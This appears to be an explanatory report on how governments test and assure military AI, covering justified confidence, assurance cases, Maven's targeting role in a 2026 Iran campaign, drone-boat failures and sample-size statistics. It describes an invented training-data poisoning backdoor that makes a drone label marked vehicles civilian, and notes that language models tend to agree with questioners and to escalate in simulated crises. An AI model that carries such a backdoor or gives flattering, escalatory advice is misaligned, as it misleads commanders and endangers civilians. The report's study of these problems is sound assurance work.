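# Security and assurance of government AI for national security

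## What is justified confidence in an AI system?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do tasks which normally take human intelligence, to find objects in imagery, sort reports, steer vehicles and draft staff papers. Most of these systems depend on machine learning. Engineers give such a system a large number of examples instead of writing the rules by which it decides. Training then adjusts the system's internal numbers, called model weights, until its answers fit the examples. Nobody can tell from the weights what the system will do with a new input, so a government that wants to rely on it needs other evidence: test results, attempts by friendly attackers to break it, trials with the people who will use it, and records of how it performed in service.

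"Justified confidence" is a common term in American defence policy for what that evidence should produce. It is a belief, based on evidence and no stronger than the evidence allows, that a system will perform as required in a stated use.

### Where the phrase comes from

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress created in 2018, popularized the phrase "justified confidence" in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its March 2021 final report. The commissioners argued that if AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders and operators would avoid them, and the systems would lose both their funding from Congress and the backing of the public. They took the phrase from an international engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and calls for stronger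 grounds when people depend more heavily on a system. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) records a September 2022 workshop of the same name on Army research.

The commission left the people in charge of a system to work out how much confidence is enough in a given circumstance. The level has to vary, since software that sorts photographs for an analyst to review requires less confidence than software that cues a missile.

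### How it differs from trust

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2021) uses an example to show the difference between trust and trustworthiness. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicized that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This might well reassure a nervous passenger, but it gives a safety regulator no evidence that the plane is safe.

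Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions. When people use it correctly, it dependably does well what its makers intend, and it dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The people who work with it also dependably use it correctly. The last condition is easy to forget. Tate cites AI systems that read medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without raising detection rates in ordinary clinical practice.

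Trustworthiness is a fact about the system and its users, whether or not anyone knows it. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a bad system or fail to trust a good one. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches what the system can do, so that users accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. Researchers measure it in experiments on human-AI teams, in which one or more people and an AI system work on a shared task and are judged by their joint result. Justified confidence is chiefly a matter for the authority that permits the system's use. Tate compares the present state of machine learning with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would carry.

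In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), a National Academies expert committee wrote that crews have traditionally accepted new aircraft because Air Force testers have earned their trust over 70 years, and that crews tend to treat trust as a yes-or-no question. AI has no comparable track record. The committee expected confidence in AI to come in degrees, to grow with use, and to mean different things to different people. A tester wants to know whether the system meets the conditions for release, an operator wants to know what happens when it degrades in the field, and a policymaker wants to know what the worst consequences could be.

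The same committee also described justified confidence as how well a system can justify its own decisions, which confuses the system's ability to explain a decision with our grounds for trusting it. A vehicle recogniser can highlight the part of the picture that led to its answer and still misidentify the vehicle. Tate offers what seems a better view, that such explanations are useful when they help people rely on the system appropriately or strengthen the evidence for a particular claim about it.

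### Five terms and one drone

Suppose an army buys a small drone that photographs vehicles from the air and labels each one military or civilian. An analyst on the ground sees the labels and decides what to report. The drone and its numbers are invented, but real systems do this kind of work. The US Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO, says the department's Maven Smart System combines sensor data to detect objects in real time.

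| Term | Definition | The question for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The probability that a system does what is required, for a stated period, in stated conditions | How likely is it to get every label right on a one-hour flight over farmland in clear weather? |
| Robustness | The degree to which performance holds when inputs or conditions differ from those expected, by chance or by an opponent's design | How much accuracy does it lose over snow, or when the crew of a truck covers it with painted cloth? |
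| Consistency | The degree to which a system behaves the same way when it gets the same task again, or the same task in other words | Does a truck get the same label on the second pass? |
| AI security | Protection of an AI system, its data and its model weights against manipulation, theft and sabotage | Could an opponent plant false examples in the training data, or steal a copy of the model to practise on? |
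| Assurance | The work of producing and judging evidence that a system is fit for a stated use, before and after it enters service | Who tested it, on what, and who checked the tests? |

A system's reliability depends heavily on the stated period in the definition. An accuracy figure that sounds excellent for one photograph is poor for a mission in which a single wrong label does serious harm. If the drone labels 98 vehicles in 100 correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes on a flight with 50 vehicles is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent.

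The same drone may be reliable but not robust. If its engineers trained it on summer photographs, its accuracy might drop from 98 per cent to 70 over snow. The National Academies committee called it a certainty that models will meet operating conditions absent from their training data. A drone can also be robust without being reliable. If it scores 75 per cent in both summer and snow, the change in conditions doesn't reduce its accuracy, but that accuracy is mediocre.

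Consistency is the property people most readily mistake for correctness. Suppose two drones each label photographs of the same ten trucks with 90 per cent accuracy. The consistent drone always labels nine trucks correctly and always mistakes the tenth, a crane truck, for a missile launcher. The inconsistent drone mislabels any truck one time in ten, at random. If both fly past the same truck twice, the consistent drone always gives the same label twice, while the inconsistent drone does so only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Yet the inconsistent drone's errors are easier to correct, because taking the majority label from three passes raises its accuracy to about 97 per cent. Extra passes do not improve the consistent drone's accuracy, and its repeated label may persuade the analyst that the crane truck is a missile launcher.

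None of this shows whether the drone is secure. An opponent with access to the training photographs could add a few hundred in which every vehicle with a yellow square on its roof is labelled "civilian". The drone would still pass every ordinary test, because none includes yellow squares, but the opponent could make it fail at will by putting them on its vehicles. This is an adversarial attack, a deliberate change to an AI system's inputs, training data or surroundings meant to make it fail. Owners bring in a red team, a group that attacks the system with their permission, to find such weaknesses before an opponent does. Security alone justifies little confidence, because a drone that nobody can tamper with may still be bad at recognising trucks.

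Unlike the other four, assurance is something people do. A drone that nobody has tested could be reliable, robust, consistent and secure, but it would have no assurance. Assurance has still succeeded if it leads the army to refuse to field the drone. Most of the evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether the engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether a system built to that specification meets its users' real need. The 2021 commission thought that the methods for older kinds of equipment could not supply enough of this evidence for AI, and called for "an entirely new type of TEVV".

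### The assurance case

Safety engineers set out such evidence in a standard form called an assurance case, which contains a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The commission took its phrase from an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard whose current edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), centres on claims supported in this way. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), similarly describes assurance as providing "a compelling case" for a system's trustworthiness. A compelling case can still be wrong, but writing it down lets a sceptic see exactly which part to challenge.

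The top claim for the drone might be that, over Central European farmland, by day, in clear weather, from 300 to 1,000 metres, the drone labels at least nine vehicles in ten correctly, and the analyst catches most of the wrong labels before anyone acts on them. The conditions at the start of that claim are the drone's operational envelope, those for which the army has tested and approved it. Three smaller claims, which follow Tate's three conditions, support the top claim.

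| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The drone labels vehicles correctly | **Weakest link:** the test photographs resemble the ones the drone will take in service | 1,900 correct labels on 2,000 photographs from a test range |
| An opponent cannot easily turn it to harm | The red team had the skill and access that a real opponent would have | A two-week red-team exercise, with a retest after repairs |
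| Analysts use it correctly | The analysts in the trial had the training and workload of analysts in the field | A trial in which 20 analysts rejected 70 of 100 wrong labels |

The evidence in the top row looks the strongest of the three, but it covers only photographs like those in the test. On such photographs, 1,900 correct labels out of 2,000 gives an accuracy of 95%, with a usual statistical margin of about one percentage point either way, comfortably above nine in ten. The vehicles on the test range were the army's own, clean and parked in the open. The enemy's will be muddy and half hidden by trees. Another 10,000 photographs from the range would shrink the margin further without making the argument any stronger. The army could collect photographs where it expects to fight, or check the drone's labels in service and reopen the case if they become less accurate. It could also narrow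 the claim, which takes little effort and is often the honest course. The commission suggested something similar, with labels that state the narrow task for which developers designed and tested a system, and new tests when someone uses it in a different setting.

One way to reduce errors is to add a second recognition model and accept a label only when both agree. If each errs once in 100 photographs, both will err together once in 10,000 only if their errors are independent. Engineers from the chip company NVIDIA, who briefed the National Academies committee on self-driving cars, explained that neural networks, the type of model in most image recognition, don't meet this condition because two networks can fail from a common cause. Two that learned from the same summer photographs, for example, may well both mislabel the same snowy scene. NVIDIA's preferred design pairs a network with software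 that follows written rules, and a third component chooses between them according to the risk. The company also told the committee that it knows of no formal method for proving an AI system correct. If that is right, an assurance case for an AI system can be stronger or weaker, but it cannot prove that the system is correct.

Different decisions can also need different assurance cases. Tate notes that permission to fly on a test range and certification for service need different arguments and evidence.

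### Narrow and general-purpose models

The drone's model is narrow. It does one task, with two possible answers, and stays the same until its owner changes it. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, does many tasks, and its developer may replace it every few months. The most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, come mostly from commercial laboratories. The Defense Department offers several through GenAI.mil, a service it opened in December 2025. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reported that the service had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks), and that the department planned to add new models.

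An assurance case starts from a stated use, but users can keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. A staff officer may ask the same model to summarise a report, translate a letter and compare two plans of attack, and good evidence that it summarises well is little evidence that it compares plans well. Its answers can also be harder to mark than a classification of a truck as military or civilian, because two competent officers can disagree about which of two summaries is better. When the developer releases a new version, the old test results describe a model that the unit no longer uses, and the new one may be better on average but worse at the task the unit relies on. The government may also know little about how the model was trained, since commercial developers commonly keep their training data private.

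Narrow models also need upkeep, so the contrast is not a clean one. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that models in service need monitoring and retraining as conditions change, and that the Air Force units that would operate them lacked the trained staff and equipment to do this. But the army decides when to retrain its drone's model, and it can test the new version on the same 2,000 photographs the next day. No comparable set of test questions covers everything people do with a general-purpose model.

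### The organisations and a change of name

In the United States, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for speeding up the Defense Department's adoption of data and AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious, high-risk research for the department, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies. The service laboratories do research for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates commercial frontier models and works with their developers on voluntary standards. In Britain, Dstl does scientific research for the Ministry of Defence, and the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier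 models for serious risks.

Several American names have changed recently. The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". The text of the order, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in federal law and leaves earlier regulations and contracts unchanged. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), and its programmes continue. The new term could be misunderstood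 because, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out, researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that outdoes people at every intellectual task. In an American government document from after September 2026, "SI" may refer to ordinary AI, such as software that distinguishes trucks from tanks.

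## Why does national security depend on robust and consistent AI?

An AI system that performs worse than its users expect can damage a country's security in five ways. It can make mistakes faster than people can catch them, have weaknesses that an opponent exploits, or give leaders bad advice in a crisis. Operators who distrust it may stop using it and lose its benefits. The supplier may also change or withdraw a system that the government relies on. The public evidence for these harms is uneven. Operators have abandoned AI systems and suppliers have withdrawn, but nobody has publicly documented a crisis that went wrong because of an AI system's advice.

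### Mistakes at speed and volume

In the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used AI-assisted targeting on a larger scale than they had ever tried. They relied on the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Defense Department. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have computers search drone video for objects. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how users select and strike targets with it. Recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target in satellite or drone pictures. A user selects one, compares the time, distance and fuel for the aircraft and weapons that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same screen. Anthropic's language model Claude helps users query and summarise the data.

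Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported on 5 March that US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, confirmed that it was using AI tools. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days. These figures all come from the US government, but news reports agree on them.

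Accounts differ on how much of the targeting AI did. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven "suggested hundreds of targets" and ranked them. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, credits Claude, working through Maven, with generating and prioritising roughly 1,000. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, disputes that. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, she says that the language models don't find targets and only speed up the steps around a decision. She also told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first day's total need not be due to AI at all. Palantir's chief technology officer lent this some support when he boasted, as Rudaw reports, that one person had targeted a thousand sites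 in two weeks, a task that took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. If so, planners may well have compiled much of the first day's list before the war.

GZERO Media (2026) also cites Manson as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Those figures describe capacity, and actual strikes averaged about 340 a day over the 38 days.

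Even so, the figure of 1,000 targets a day helps show what an error rate means. Suppose a system proposes that many and 20 people review them, each working ten hours a day and taking half an hour to check one target against other sources. Together they can check 400 a day. Suppose also that they catch 70 per cent of the wrong targets they examine, the same rate as the analysts in the invented drone trial.

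| Error rate | Wrong identifications in 1,000 | Wrong ones nobody examines | Wrong ones left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 | about 7 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 36 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 144 |

Giving every target half an hour would take 50 reviewers. If the 20 reviewers have to check every target, each target gets 12 minutes, or less than two and a half minutes at 5,000 targets a day. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the Army's goal is 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike it, which would give a team of 20 only 72 seconds for each decision.

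The table treats errors as random, which makes some systems look better than they are and others look worse. A system like the consistent drone, which mistook the same crane truck for a missile launcher every time, could repeat one mistake 50 times. A reviewer who spots the pattern can take all 50 off the list at once, but if nobody does, they all stay on it.

On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, American maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school, and that it was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Klare considers AI's role unclear.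 If the preliminary assessment is right, the strike is better evidence of weak review than of a weak model, because even a perfect recognition model can't correct an old map unless someone uses it to check the map.

### Sixty per cent against 84

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy predate the war and come from a Bloomberg article about the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which OODA Loop (2024) excerpted on 29 February. According to the Kyiv Independent's account of the article, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in snow. Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, applies the figures to objects in general and adds that Maven's training data was skewed towards deserts. Neither summary gives the number of pictures, how sharp they were, how long the soldiers had, or how often the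 soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

The last gap matters most. A system that finds 60 of 100 tanks has missed 40, but we cannot work out from this how many of the things it calls tanks are something else. So putting 40 per cent in the table above would be a mistake.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the conditions. Defense One (2017) described Maven's first field trial, on video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. The software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and about 80 per cent after just over a week and several updates. The 2024 test involved different objects, pictures and places, so its lower accuracy presumably does not mean that Maven got worse.

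Nobody seems to have published a newer comparison. CSIS writes that Maven has "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 but gives no accuracy figure. War on the Rocks calls the 2024 numbers the latest public ones and concludes that no outsider can tell whether the gap has closed, widened or reversed. The 2024 numbers describe one version of the software and shouldn't be used to estimate its accuracy in Iran.

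### Weaknesses that an opponent can use

An opponent who learns that a system struggles in snow can wait for a snowfall before moving its tanks. It can exploit any other weakness it discovers in the same way, and each discovery is more valuable when the system is widely used. Maven is used by some NATO allies and every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber. A disguise that fools Maven in one place could work in the others until engineers retrain the model.

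The clearest evidence of opponents deliberately degrading unmanned systems comes from Ukraine. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that, according to the American arms maker Anduril, electronic jamming early in the war cut the effective hit rates of many drones to between 10 and 15 per cent, and Anduril's own Altius and Ghost drones struggled. Jamming attacks radio and navigation signals, not the AI model, but it is a main reason the Defense Department wants drones that can find targets without a radio link. Those drones depend more heavily on recognition software. Bateman and Manson discuss how engineers retrained Maven's algorithms on pictures of Chinese warships for use on drones. The algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, but automatic target recognition on these drones has not been a success. Manson told Hendrix that on small drone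 boats, spray on the lens could make the software lose the ship it was tracking.

Neither CSIS nor Klare reports any Iranian attempt to deceive Maven. The evidence about attacks on the recognition models themselves still comes mostly from experiments.

### Bad advice in a crisis

Some military staffs want language models to do more than summarise. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

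Suppose radar shows an opponent's aircraft dispersing from their bases at night. One staff officer asks a model whether this looks like preparation for an attack, and another asks whether it looks like a routine exercise. A model that tends to agree with the person asking could answer yes to both. Targeting errors are spread over thousands of decisions, and staff can correct some of them the next day, but a crisis may involve only one decision, with no chance to correct it later.

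Manson told Bateman that models tend to agree with the questioner and that several studies of simulated crises found that models tend to escalate. She said the US military is beginning to try such questions on models, though she doubts commanders rely on the answers. No public account links a real crisis decision to a model's bad advice, so the concern is based on simulations and reasoning. The lack of a known case isn't very reassuring, since governments would probably classify one.

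### Systems that operators will not use

Project Maven sent some of its first algorithms to American drone analysts in Somalia, who soon switched them off. Manson told Hendrix that the software examined each frame of video separately, so its detections were inconsistent. It would detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, which made its labels flicker on and off. It also marked far too many things. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software, and it eventually detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. The analysts had good reason to give up on the early version, and without that visit they might never have tried the better one.

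Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because the drones had problems, and have not fielded them since, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and are not signs of underlying flaws.

In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats off California. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and idled in the water, becoming a hazard to other vessels. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was corrected and vetted immediately. The Navy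 said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril has acknowledged that a software fault left several boats needing a tow, and said engineers fixed it before testing resumed.

Two more accidents followed that summer with other companies' equipment. Reuters reported on 20 August that a drone boat had stalled in a July test and that a second had struck it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. He was rescued and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another company. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20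 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stands behind the safety of its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

The summer accidents arose from problems in how different companies' programs interacted, or from people misjudging what a boat would do. None of these accounts attributes a failure to a recognition model mistaking one thing for another. An army that tested only whether its drone labels objects correctly would miss faults like those in the summer accidents.

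### Dependence on a supplier

Google first worked on Project Maven but declined to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir took over the work, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion. The Defense Department then also came to depend on Anthropic, the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Claude powered Maven's language features. After a 2026 dispute between the department and Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* noted that US forces kept using it in Iran even after the order.

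In remarks quoted by CSIS, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. The department has since cleared eight vendors for its most secret networks. Losing one vendor is now less dangerous, but test results for Claude do not apply to a model that replaces it.

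There is good evidence that suppliers leave and are hard to replace, but less evidence of harm. Palantir replaced Google, and Claude stayed in service through the first phase of the war. Fears of a sudden loss of service in combat, or of harm from a bad update, still rest more on reasoning than on evidence.

### The case for fielding sooner

Someone who wants AI in service quickly can accept most of this and still think that more caution would lead to more deaths. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Lists of AI failures don't include ambushes that were missed because no one was watching the video. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, has said that before his people had such tools, they spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Soldiers who served in Afghanistan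 told Manson that Palantir's records of past incidents had saved their lives. If China attacked Taiwan while a useful system was still in testing, American forces would have to fight without it.

Advocates of speed also argue that the system should be compared with what people do unaided, which is often not very good. Manson recounts a 2001 strike in Afghanistan that involved no machine learning. A targeting device ran out of battery and, when it came back on, reset its coordinates to its own position, so the missile hit the Americans who had called for it. Probasco writes that the Army's process for firing on a target is manual, inefficient and open to error without Maven. Using Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

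Even the 60 per cent figure looks better when time is short. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly through a large set of pictures, and analysts have time to check half. At 84 per cent they would find 42 tanks, while Maven would check every picture and find 60. At these rates, the analysts would find more tanks than Maven only if they could check more than about 71 per cent of the pictures. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which could reverse the result.

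Other faults appear only in use. Soldiers working with Maven noticed that it performed worse as the weather changed, and they and the developers improved it within the programme's 90-day cycle of development and exercises. Anduril says that it redesigned its Ghost drone after Ukrainian units reported problems, and that the new version, Ghost X, later met performance standards in US government electronic warfare tests. The company admits that it fails often across thousands of tests a year. Semafor's writer thinks that if product failures in testing are the worst charge against Anduril, it is doing very well. The Army seems to agree, since it signed an enterprise contract with the company. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that the contract was a sign that the government sees Anduril's technology as repeatable and scalable.

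This is a strong case for early trials but a weaker one for relying on a system before anyone has measured it. A boat that stalls in an exercise can be towed home, but a targeting error in a city may hit a school. Manson's military sources would similarly accept more risk from algorithms in a sea battle, where a miss hits water. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is about efficiency and does not show that the smaller team made fewer mistakes.

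Better evidence could settle much of the disagreement. The most useful would be a trial in which teams with and without the system work through the same cases in the same time, and both false alarms and missed targets are counted. If the assisted teams made fewer serious errors, including in bad weather and against deception, delay would be hard to defend. The military could also publish, for a campaign like Iran, how many targets the software proposed, how many the reviewers rejected, how long they spent on each, and how many strikes hit the wrong target. To test the claim that only use reveals faults, investigators could examine the failures found in service and estimate how many a few more weeks of testing would have caught. The larger that share, the stronger the case for waiting. Manson has heard the argument that Maven makes such reviews easier because it tags every piece of data, so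 the military may already hold many of the records.

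## How much testing does it take to trust a military AI system?

How long an army should wait before fielding a system depends on what it would learn from more testing. There is a formula for simple devices. If 299 fuses picked at random from a production line all work, the army can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of the line's fuses work. This assumes that the trials are independent, that they match the conditions of use, and that nobody changes the design afterwards. All three assumptions tend to fail for AI systems, so testers need other evidence as well and have to keep testing after the system enters service.

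### The test sequence

According to the National Academies committee, the US Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two phases that don't overlap. In developmental testing, engineers check that the aircraft is safe to fly and meets its technical specification. In operational testing, ordinary crews try to carry out missions with it in conditions as close as possible to combat. An aircraft that fails the operational test goes back to developmental testing. The committee concluded that this process fails for AI, because a model needs retraining and new tests as conditions change. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test and maintain AI. The few examples of AI it knew of, such as Project Maven, had been added to larger systems already in service, outside the usual acquisition process.

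Under the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), testers still do both kinds of test, but they start earlier and continue after the system is fielded. For the hypothetical drone that labels vehicles as military or civilian, the sequence might look like this.

| Stage | What testers start with | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
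| Requirement | The mission, and the harm that each kind of error would do | Measurable limits on each kind of error |
| Operational envelope | The places and weather in which the army expects to fly | Limits on terrain, light, weather and altitude, and a list of conditions to test |
| Data and model tests | Labelled photographs and a trained model | Error rates on photographs that the model has never processed |
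| Integration | The model, the camera, the aircraft and the analyst's screen | Error rates and delays for the assembled system |
| Developmental test | A prototype and its technical specification | Measured limits and a list of faults |
| Operational test | Finished drones, ordinary analysts and a realistic mission | The joint result of analysts and drone |
| Monitoring | Pictures, labels and corrections from service | Warnings of falling accuracy, and decisions to retrain or withdraw the model |

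Testing can go wrong before anyone has trained a model, if the requirement is badly written. The Department of Defense gives the example of a detector for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the developer only for catching attacks, training will make the model more likely to raise the alarm, perhaps so often that troops cannot use it. Rewarding accuracy alone also fails, because a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but would never warn of an attack. For the drone, the army needs one limit on how many military vehicles it labels civilian and another on how many civilian vehicles it labels military. Developers cannot set these limits alone, because the right trade-off depends on what commanders would do with each label.

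An operational envelope is easier to define for an aircraft than for an AI model. An aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly with height and speed, and engineers know from physics where it doesn't, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a model's performance will suddenly drop, so failures may be scattered throughout the envelope, not just at its edges. A drone that labels trucks correctly from 400 and 500 metres could mislabel them from 450 metres when the sun is low.

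For the model tests, developers typically set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data, and they may reserve some of this for outside testers. A poor split can make the model look much better than it is. If photographs of one truck, taken a second apart, end up in both the training set and the test set, the model can score well by recognising that particular truck. A test set that differs too much from the training data is also unhelpful, because the model fails and testers learn little about why. The department says measures of how well a dataset matches the expected battlefield are "generally lacking", so experts must use their judgement. In some programmes the government cannot test the model separately, and has to infer its weaknesses from how the whole system behaves.

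Engineers then integrate the model in steps, first in a digital simulation, then with some real hardware, in a prototype, and finally in a near-production version. They find faults that tests of the model could not show, such as a dirty lens or a delay between the camera and the analyst's screen. If they trace a fault to the model, they may have to collect new data, retrain it and repeat the earlier tests, while others on the programme want to press ahead.

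During developmental testing, the department wants separate measurements of average and worst-case performance. To measure the average, testers can fly a drone in a planned set of conditions and estimate how it would perform in the conditions between them. That estimate assumes that performance changes smoothly, so it tends to make a model seem more predictable than it is. To find the worst cases, testers use each result to choose the next test, moving towards conditions in which the drone did badly. Some failures are still hard to reproduce. A drone that mislabelled a truck in the morning may label it correctly in the afternoon because the shadows have moved.

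Operational testing can fail if the wrong people take part. The department advises testing with representative troops rather than "engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews", meaning unusually skilled crews. It also wants testers to check that a good result came about for the right reason. For example, an analyst who corrects the drone because he knows which trucks belong to the test range will not be able to do so in a war.

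After a system is fielded, testers watch for drift, a fall in performance as conditions come to differ from the training data. They can compare recent pictures with the training set, but only if the drone records its camera images and the model's outputs. The National Academies committee pointed out that commercial tools for this often assume a constant fast connection, which units near a front line may lack, and it knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs. Some developers of self-driving cars reduce the amount of data they collect by recording selectively when the driver and the AI disagree. An army could likewise save the pictures on which an analyst overrules the drone, but this would miss every wrong label that the analyst accepts.

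### How many successes are enough?

The formula treats each trial as a success or a failure. For the drone, a trial might be one flight, and a success a flight with every vehicle correctly labelled. Suppose the system succeeds with probability R each time. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence choose n so that a system with reliability R or worse would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. More generally, for confidence C:

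Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The inequality reverses in the second step because ln(R) is negative. To allow one failure, testers add the chance of exactly one failure in n trials and solve Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C by trying values of n.

| Reliability to show, at 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 29 | 46 |
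| 99 per cent | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9 per cent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below a given level, testers need roughly three divided by that rate in failure-free trials. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten times as many. Live tests soon become impractical. The 412th Test Wing, a large Air Force unit in California, flies just over 1,900 test missions a year across all its aircraft, according to the National Academies. It would have to devote every mission for about 19 months to one system to complete 3,000 trials.

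The 95 per cent confidence level means that at most 5 per cent of systems at or below the required reliability would pass the test by luck. It does not mean that a system which passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because if a developer submits only bad systems, every one that passes is bad.

A strict test can also reject good systems. A system that is 99.9 per cent reliable has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. With 473 trials and one failure allowed, the chance of rejecting it falls to about 8 per cent, which may be worth the extra 174 trials. Testers have to choose between the plans before testing starts. If they start with 299 trials and extend the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, a system that is 99 per cent reliable will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

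### Why the formula flatters AI

Under the formula, a test report with 3,000 correct labels and no wrong ones supports a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability per label only if the labels are independent trials. If the 3,000 pictures came from 30 passes over parked trucks, 100 pictures to a pass, and the model gets either all or none of the pictures in a pass right, the report contains only 30 independent trials, enough to support a claim of 90 per cent. Running the same pictures through the model again doesn't help, because an unchanged recognition model normally gives the same answers. Language models can vary from run to run, but repeated runs of one question still provide little evidence about other questions.

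The trials must also cover the conditions of use, in about the right proportions. Suppose the drone passes 299 test flights in summer, when its true reliability is 99 per cent, but its reliability over snow is only 70 per cent. If a fifth of its real flights are over snow, its overall reliability is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 70, or about 93 per cent. The army could correct for this if it knew how often the drone would fly over snow. But an enemy who waits for snow can push reliability towards 70 per cent, however rare snow is. Random sampling cannot account for an opponent who picks the conditions, so owners also use red teams.

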